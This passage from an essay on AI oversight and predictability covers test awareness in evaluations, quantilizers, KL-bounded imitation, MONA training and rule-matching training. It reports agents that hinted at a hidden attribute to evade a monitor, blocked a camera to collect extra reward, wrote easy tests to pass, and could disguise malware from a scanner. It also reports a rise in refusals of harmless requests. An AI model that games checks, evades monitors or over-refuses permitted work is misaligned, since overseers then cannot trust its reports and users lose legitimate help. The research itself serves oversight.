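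Developers therefore try to make models suspect a test equally often in tests and in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between suspicion caused by the task and suspicion caused by the artificial environment. An odd request that makes a model suspect a test will also do so in real use, so the forecast can still be sound. A fake file system that makes the model suspicious is a problem, because real users don't have one.

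*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a check of this kind. Another model counted how often Beam mentioned being in a test. Beam did so about as often in tests as it did on prompts from real use, except in tests of attempts to trick it into breaking its rules. This is encouraging, but the check can't detect suspicion that Beam didn't express.

An overseer who uses only the tests that the model failed to recognise may lose the ones she most needs. The notes on Claude Mythos Preview report that clear cases of test awareness appeared mainly in the most extreme scenarios, such as one in which the model learns that a misaligned AI has stolen it, and in scenarios that researchers had designed to look like tests. Discarding those would leave her with evidence about ordinary situations.

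Evaluators disagree about how much awareness of being tested is too much for a reliable assessment. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said that it was in a test. For Claude Mythos Preview, internal activity suggested that the model was considering that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Anthropic judged this rate low enough that, together with other evidence, it had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual situations.

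An overseer needs tests that an agent can't distinguish from real work to get an unbiased count of its failures, but the agent may be better than she is at telling them apart. Heidari and colleagues cite evidence that evaluation awareness increases with model size. If that continues, the successor to today's purchasing agent may recognize a test environment that today's agent mistakes for real work.

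## Making an agent predictable and what that costs

Designers can restrict an agent to choices that people might have made, reward it only for steps whose purpose an overseer can see, or train it to follow rules it has stated. These methods can make the agent easier to predict, but they can also stop it from doing some of what made it useful.

### Why overseers want predictability

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) compare AI with the law. Courts follow precedent even when a judge can think of a better ruling, so that people can sign contracts knowing how a court will enforce them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky want AI systems that take over such roles to be predictable for the same reason. The standard ISO/IEC 22989 defines predictability as a property that lets stakeholders make reliable assumptions about a system's output.

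In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, the economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) worries about markets in which AI agents learn how people respond but people can't predict the agents. He thinks the benefits of AI in finance will probably outweigh the risks, but he suggests preparing for the bad case with simpler central-bank rules and separate markets that people could fall back on.

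Predictability also helps an overseer notice faults. If the purchasing agent has never paid an invoice without an order number, one such payment is a reason to stop it and investigate. An unexpected move by Stockfish gives the club player no such warning, because about two thirds of its moves differ from what she expects even when it is working properly.

A predictable agent can still be harmful. An agent that pays every invoice under $10,000 without reading it is very easy to predict, but a fraudster can predict it too. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) mentions a program trained on a boat-racing game that drove in a small circle to hit the same boost and never finished the race. Anyone who had watched a few laps could have predicted the next one. Such a prediction makes people safer only if someone can use it to stop or repair the agent.

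### Choosing from the best of what people would do

An agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility will do something bizarre whenever that scores best. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, which doesn't care whether it causes a crash. It also summarises Jessica Taylor's proposal for a less extreme design, the quantilizer.

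A quantilizer needs a base distribution, *γ*, which gives the probability that some trusted source would take each action. For the purchasing agent, the source could be the company's clerks. The designer also picks a number *q* between 0 and 1. The agent then chooses in three steps:

1. It ranks the possible actions by expected utility.
2. Starting from the top, it keeps actions until their base probabilities add up to *q*.
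3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

With *q* = 0.01, the agent picks at random from the best 1% of what the clerks might do. With *q* = 1, it imitates them, and as *q* approaches zero, its choice approaches the best action any clerk might take.

The kept actions had a total probability of *q* and now have a total probability of 1, so each has become 1/*q* times as likely. (The last action on the list may rise by less, because the agent may need only part of its probability to reach *q*.) All other actions now have probability zero. If *P*(*a*) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action *a*, then for every action

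*P*(*a*) ≤ *γ*(*a*)/*q*.

Now suppose that each action does some harm *c*(*a*), which is never negative and which the utility function leaves out. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ *P*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *γ*(*a*)*c*(*a*).

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times the clerks' expected harm. If a clerk does $1 of unnoticed harm per order on average, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 does at most $100 per order on average. This limit holds for every kind of harm, including kinds the designer never thought of. According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected utility.

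The first inequality also limits the extra surprise an overseer faces if she forecasts the quantilizer's choices using the clerks' probabilities instead of its own. For a choice *a*, the extra surprise is log₂(*P*(*a*)/*γ*(*a*)) bits, which is at most log₂(1/*q*), or 6.6 bits when *q* = 0.01. Her total surprise can still be large if the clerks are hard to predict.

A quantilizer that uses human play as its base must limit how often it plays strong but unusual moves, such as Move 37. Google put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000, so the quantilizer could choose it no more often than the last column shows, even if it correctly rated the move as the best on the board.

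| *q* | Largest increase in any action's probability | Largest extra surprise | Highest chance of playing Move 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 bits | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 3.3 bits | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 6.6 bits | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 times | 13.3 bits | 100% |

A designer who wants Move 37 every time must accept that expected harm could rise 10,000-fold. The limit depends only on how likely a human would be to take an action, so no value of *q* allows rare brilliant actions while excluding equally rare disastrous ones.

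The guarantee is also weaker than it looks when ordinary actions have large hidden effects. Suppose that 1% of the clerks' choices bring a hidden gain of $1,000 and another 1% bring a hidden loss of $1,000. The 1% that the agent ranks highest might be exactly the choices with hidden losses, in which case it loses $1,000 on every order. This is still within the bound, because the clerks' losses, not counting their gains, average $10 per order and the agent's are 100 times as large. But the agent no longer has the gains that offset the clerks' losses. Carey proves that when hidden gains and losses can both be unlimited, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

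Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple video games whose rewards left out part of what the designer wanted. In one, a one-legged robot was meant to hop forward, but the agent was rewarded for leaning forward. An agent that fully optimised this reward leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than full optimisers in all three games. They clearly beat imitation of human players in the hopping game but did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. LessWrong's *Quantilization* entry describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

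### Many choices in a row

A limit on each choice becomes very loose over a long series. If an agent applies *q* = 0.01 to each of ten choices separately, the whole sequence can be 100¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. The extra surprise can reach 66 bits. Something the clerks would do once in 10²⁰ attempts could then happen every time.

The ten-move game from earlier, in which a player must choose correctly between left and right on every move, shows the problem. Suppose the coin-flipper is the base distribution and the quantilizer knows which options are correct. If it applies *q* = 0.01 to each move, it always chooses correctly, because the correct option has a base probability of 50% and the quantilizer samples only from the top 1%. It therefore wins every game, which makes the winning sequence 1,024 times as likely as it is for the coin-flipper, even though no single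 move could become more than 100 times as likely.

The agent could instead rank whole sequences of ten moves and apply *q* = 0.01 once. The 100-fold limit then holds for the entire game, but the agent wins only 100 games in 1,024, or 9.8%. A purchasing agent that handled 1,000 orders a year would have to spread the same 6.6 bits over the whole year, an average of 0.0066 bits per order. It could depart from the clerks' habits in a few important cases or very slightly in many.

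### When the base is only a prediction of people

In practice nobody knows the exact probability that a clerk would take each action, so a designer has to train a model to imitate the clerks and use its predictions as the base. Chatbot developers do something similar when they train a model to earn rewards but penalise it for moving too far from a base model that predicts text. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra surprise described earlier. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how this approach can fail.

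Suppose the clerks never split a large order in two to avoid needing a manager's approval. Their records can't rule out such splitting, so an imitation model trained only on those records might assign it a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that splits one order in 1,000 is then at zero distance from the imitation model but infinitely far from the clerks. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 and this model as its base could split up to 10% of orders.

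Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about a very careful, open-minded imitator, which considers every computer program that might describe how the clerks choose. It works like this:

1. The imitator gives shorter programs more weight. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight.
2. Take any program that fits the clerks' records. Change it so that it behaves the same until something happens for the first time, such as an order in a new currency, and then does whatever earns the most reward.
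3. If this change adds *Δ* bits, the changed program has at least 2<sup>−*Δ*</sup> times the weight of the original. The records can't alter that ratio, because both programs predict them equally well.
4. When the new event happens, the agent can therefore start pursuing reward at a total cost of about *Δ* bits, however long it continues.

If *Δ* is 20, for example, the agent could make 1,000 choices that no clerk would make while averaging 0.02 bits of distance per choice. Collecting more records helps very little, because there is nearly always some simple event that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

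No real computer could run this imitator, so the researchers looked for the same pattern in a language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. The base model, Mixtral, also played the student. They limited the agent's distance from Mixtral over the whole conversation to either 14.4 or 28.9 bits.

The agent learned to say nothing, because a silent student counts as neutral and earns the agent half the maximum reward, which is more reliable than trying to cheer the student up. The agent used most of its budget on its first few empty replies. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget. GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared transcripts in pairs.

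| Comparison | First judged better | First judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 28.9-bit teacher against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 14.4-bit teacher against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 28.9-bit teacher against 14.4-bit teacher | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The training made the teacher both easier to predict and worse. A budget of 14.4 bits lets the agent reliably do something that Mixtral would do about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher kept answering a student with silence in even one in 22,000 of the human conversations used to train such a model. The experiment shows an agent using up its budget on a simple behaviour that people would rarely choose. It doesn't confirm the whole theorem, because the agent settled on silence since it was simple and earned high reward, not because it had found a way to seize control of its rewards.

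Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which uses several plausible models of the clerks and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models put the probability of order-splitting at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 5,000 and zero, the imitator gives it zero. If one of the models is correct, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the clerks do, so a limit on distance from the imitator is at least as strict as a limit on distance from the clerks.

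The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. In theory, these requests become rare over time. But nobody knows how to build this imitator with a realistic amount of computing, and Cohen and colleagues accept that avoiding "radically inhuman behavior" could limit what a superhuman agent can achieve.

### Rewarding only steps the overseer can see the point of

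While a quantilizer limits how unusual an action can be, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) limits where an agent's long-term plans can come from. The method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, changes how designers train an agent by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards).

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to take the action that maximises

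reward now + expected rewards from all later steps.

An action can therefore become a habit because it pays off 50 steps later, even if nobody understands why. A MONA agent learns to maximise

reward now + the overseer's estimate of how much this step will help later.

The overseer must make her estimate without seeing what the step leads to. Suppose the purchasing agent cancels a contract to get a better offer in six months. Ordinary training would reinforce the cancellation once the offer arrived. MONA reinforces it only if the overseer can see beforehand why cancelling might help.

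She only has to see the value of the cancellation once the agent proposes it, not predict it. Seeing its value is often easier than thinking of it, so a MONA agent can outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if she accurately scores each action by how well she would do after it, the agent does at least as well as she would. In chess, the club player would rate each of the agent's moves by her chance of winning if she took over the game from there. The agent would play better than she does but far worse than Stockfish. Farquhar and colleagues say that Move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, for a MONA agent, because the move's value surprised people.

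They compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings where an agent could cheat by combining several steps.

| Setting | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced | What MONA gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests for a program, then the program | Very easy tests, and code that passed them without solving the problem | Better tests and better code | Measured reward only |
| Summarising a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then deciding from the summary | Summaries that secretly revealed nationality | Decisions that ignored nationality | Accuracy that depended on using nationality |
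| Pushing one box into a hole watched by a camera | Blocking the camera, then pushing in two boxes | Pushing in one box | The reward for the second box |

In the programming setting, the overseer checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the whole problem. The agent with ordinary training earned more reward than the MONA agent, but its code did worse on a separate set of thorough tests, so the MONA agent's lower reward did not mean worse code.

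In the loan setting, the researchers built the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision, while cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. MONA reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and ordinary training scored higher. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the ordinarily trained agent learned to hint at it through tone. One summary said that a Welsh applicant had a very low debt-to-income ratio, while the summary for an otherwise identical English applicant stressed how little disposable income she had.

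*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures for neural-network agents in the camera setting, drawn from the original researchers' released data. Agents given ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of trials and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while those trained with MONA never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction game in which agents could collude by taking turns winning at low prices. Agents with ordinary training tried colluding but didn't settle on it, so the game couldn't show whether MONA would have prevented collusion.

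These results depend heavily on where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the decision from the agent's summary, and based the approval on the outcome. The agent again learned to hint at nationality, even though it was still optimising only one step. Relying on a more capable adviser can cause the same problem. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hint and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then reward the hint without knowing about it.

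The camera results used approval computed from a policy that already behaved as intended. Heath replaced this with approval from a trained model, which is closer to what a real overseer would have. The best version still never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of trials. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, which may explain most of the failure.

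MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming setting, an agent could write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Designers must therefore make each step small enough for an overseer to judge. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which could do too little harm to justify the loss of performance. They developed it for agents much more capable than people, for which ordinary checks might fail.

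### Training a model to match its own description

Models predicted their own behaviour poorly when asked, but developers could try to make their answers true. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct state rules for handling ten kinds of sensitive request, such as requests for personal information. They then trained the model to make its rules match its behaviour, its behaviour match its rules, or both. Eight AI judges with different moral outlooks scored whether each response followed the rule.

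To measure predictability, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to forecast whether the trained model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests. Gemini made its forecasts with and without reading the model's rule. The figures in the last column are calculated from the accuracy without the rule and the published gain from reading it.

| Training | Forecasts correct without the rule | Forecasts correct with the rule |
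|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | About 71% |
| Rules trained to match behaviour | 73.2% | About 95% |
| Behaviour trained to match rules | 78.5% | About 72% |

Training the behaviour made the model easier to predict, but only for a forecaster who hadn't read its rule. Pres and colleagues suggest that the original rules were too vague to teach the model anything specific, so it moved towards the typical responses of a well-behaved AI model, which Gemini could already guess. A comparison supports this explanation. When the researchers trained the model on whether it would endorse its own responses, without any stated rule, forecasts made without a rule were right 81.5% of the time.

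This training reduced the model's failure rate on a standard set of harmful requests from 15.0% to 0.5%. But it also made the model refuse more harmless requests, up from 1% to 10%. (Another passage in the paper implies that the model refused 3% before the training.) The model's score on a general-knowledge test changed by no more than about two percentage points.

Training the rules that describe a model improved forecasts much more than making the model more conventional did, and it left the model's behaviour almost unchanged. Training the rules is therefore the better option for an overseer who only wants to know what a model will refuse. It helped much less with another model, Qwen3-8B, which complied with nearly everything, so there were few refusals to learn a precise rule from.

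Refusing or answering a request is also much easier to describe than playing chess. Pres and colleagues warn that their method may discourage effective strategies that are hard to put into words. If Stockfish could make only moves that a short general rule would justify, it would lose many of its best ones.

### Checking the product instead

An overseer can also let an agent surprise her and then check what it has produced. This works best in mathematics, and the Jacobian conjecture is an example. The conjecture, from 1939, is about functions that turn one list of numbers into another using only polynomials, such as *x*² + 3*y*. A function's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks the space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial function can always reverse the original.

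By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Anyone can check such a counterexample with two calculations. The first confirms that the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. The second confirms that the function gives the same output for two different lists of numbers. This means the function has no inverse, because an inverse would have to turn that one output back into two different inputs.

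In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it. A mathematician would have had to find the counterexample herself to predict exactly what Fable would write, but she needs only algebra to trust the result, regardless of how the model found it or what it was trying to do.

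The overseer of a purchasing agent can sometimes do the same. If the agent finds a cheaper way to combine 200 deliveries, she can add up the prices and compare the dates before she signs anything. She benefits from a good plan she would never have thought of, and if the plan is bad, she loses only the time she spent checking it.

This approach needs a check that covers everything she cares about. The calculations for the Jacobian counterexample settle the whole question, but a program can pass its tests and still be broken, particularly if the agent wrote the tests. Human checkers can also accept wrong answers, as many did in the *Nature* study.

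Checks can also become less reliable if developers use them as rewards. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that earns money by sending malicious software until a scanner catches it. If developers penalise the agent for each alarm, it may learn to compress the software so that the scanner no longer recognises it. They compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

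### Actions that take effect before anyone can check them

An overseer can check a proof before anyone uses it, but many of an agent's actions have effects that nobody can inspect beforehand. When the purchasing agent signs a contract with a cheap new supplier, the overseer can check the price and the signatures, but the contract looks the same whether the supplier will deliver for ten years or soon go bankrupt. To judge whether signing was a good idea, she has to forecast what the supplier will do, or wait.

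An overseer who waits for an agent to fail must be able to repair the damage. Farquhar and colleagues point out that correcting an agent after a failure assumes that someone notices the failure, that the designers can fix it without breaking the agent, that they can switch the agent off and replace it, and that they can do all this before the agent causes serious harm. Wiener's warning about fast machines concerned this time limit.

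A trial run can reveal some of an action's effects in advance, as when a programmer tests new software on a copy of the company's database. It works less well when the effects depend on other people. A large share trade changes the price as soon as other traders see it, so testing it on the real market means making the trade. A test in a simulated market is only as accurate as the simulator's forecast of how those traders will react.
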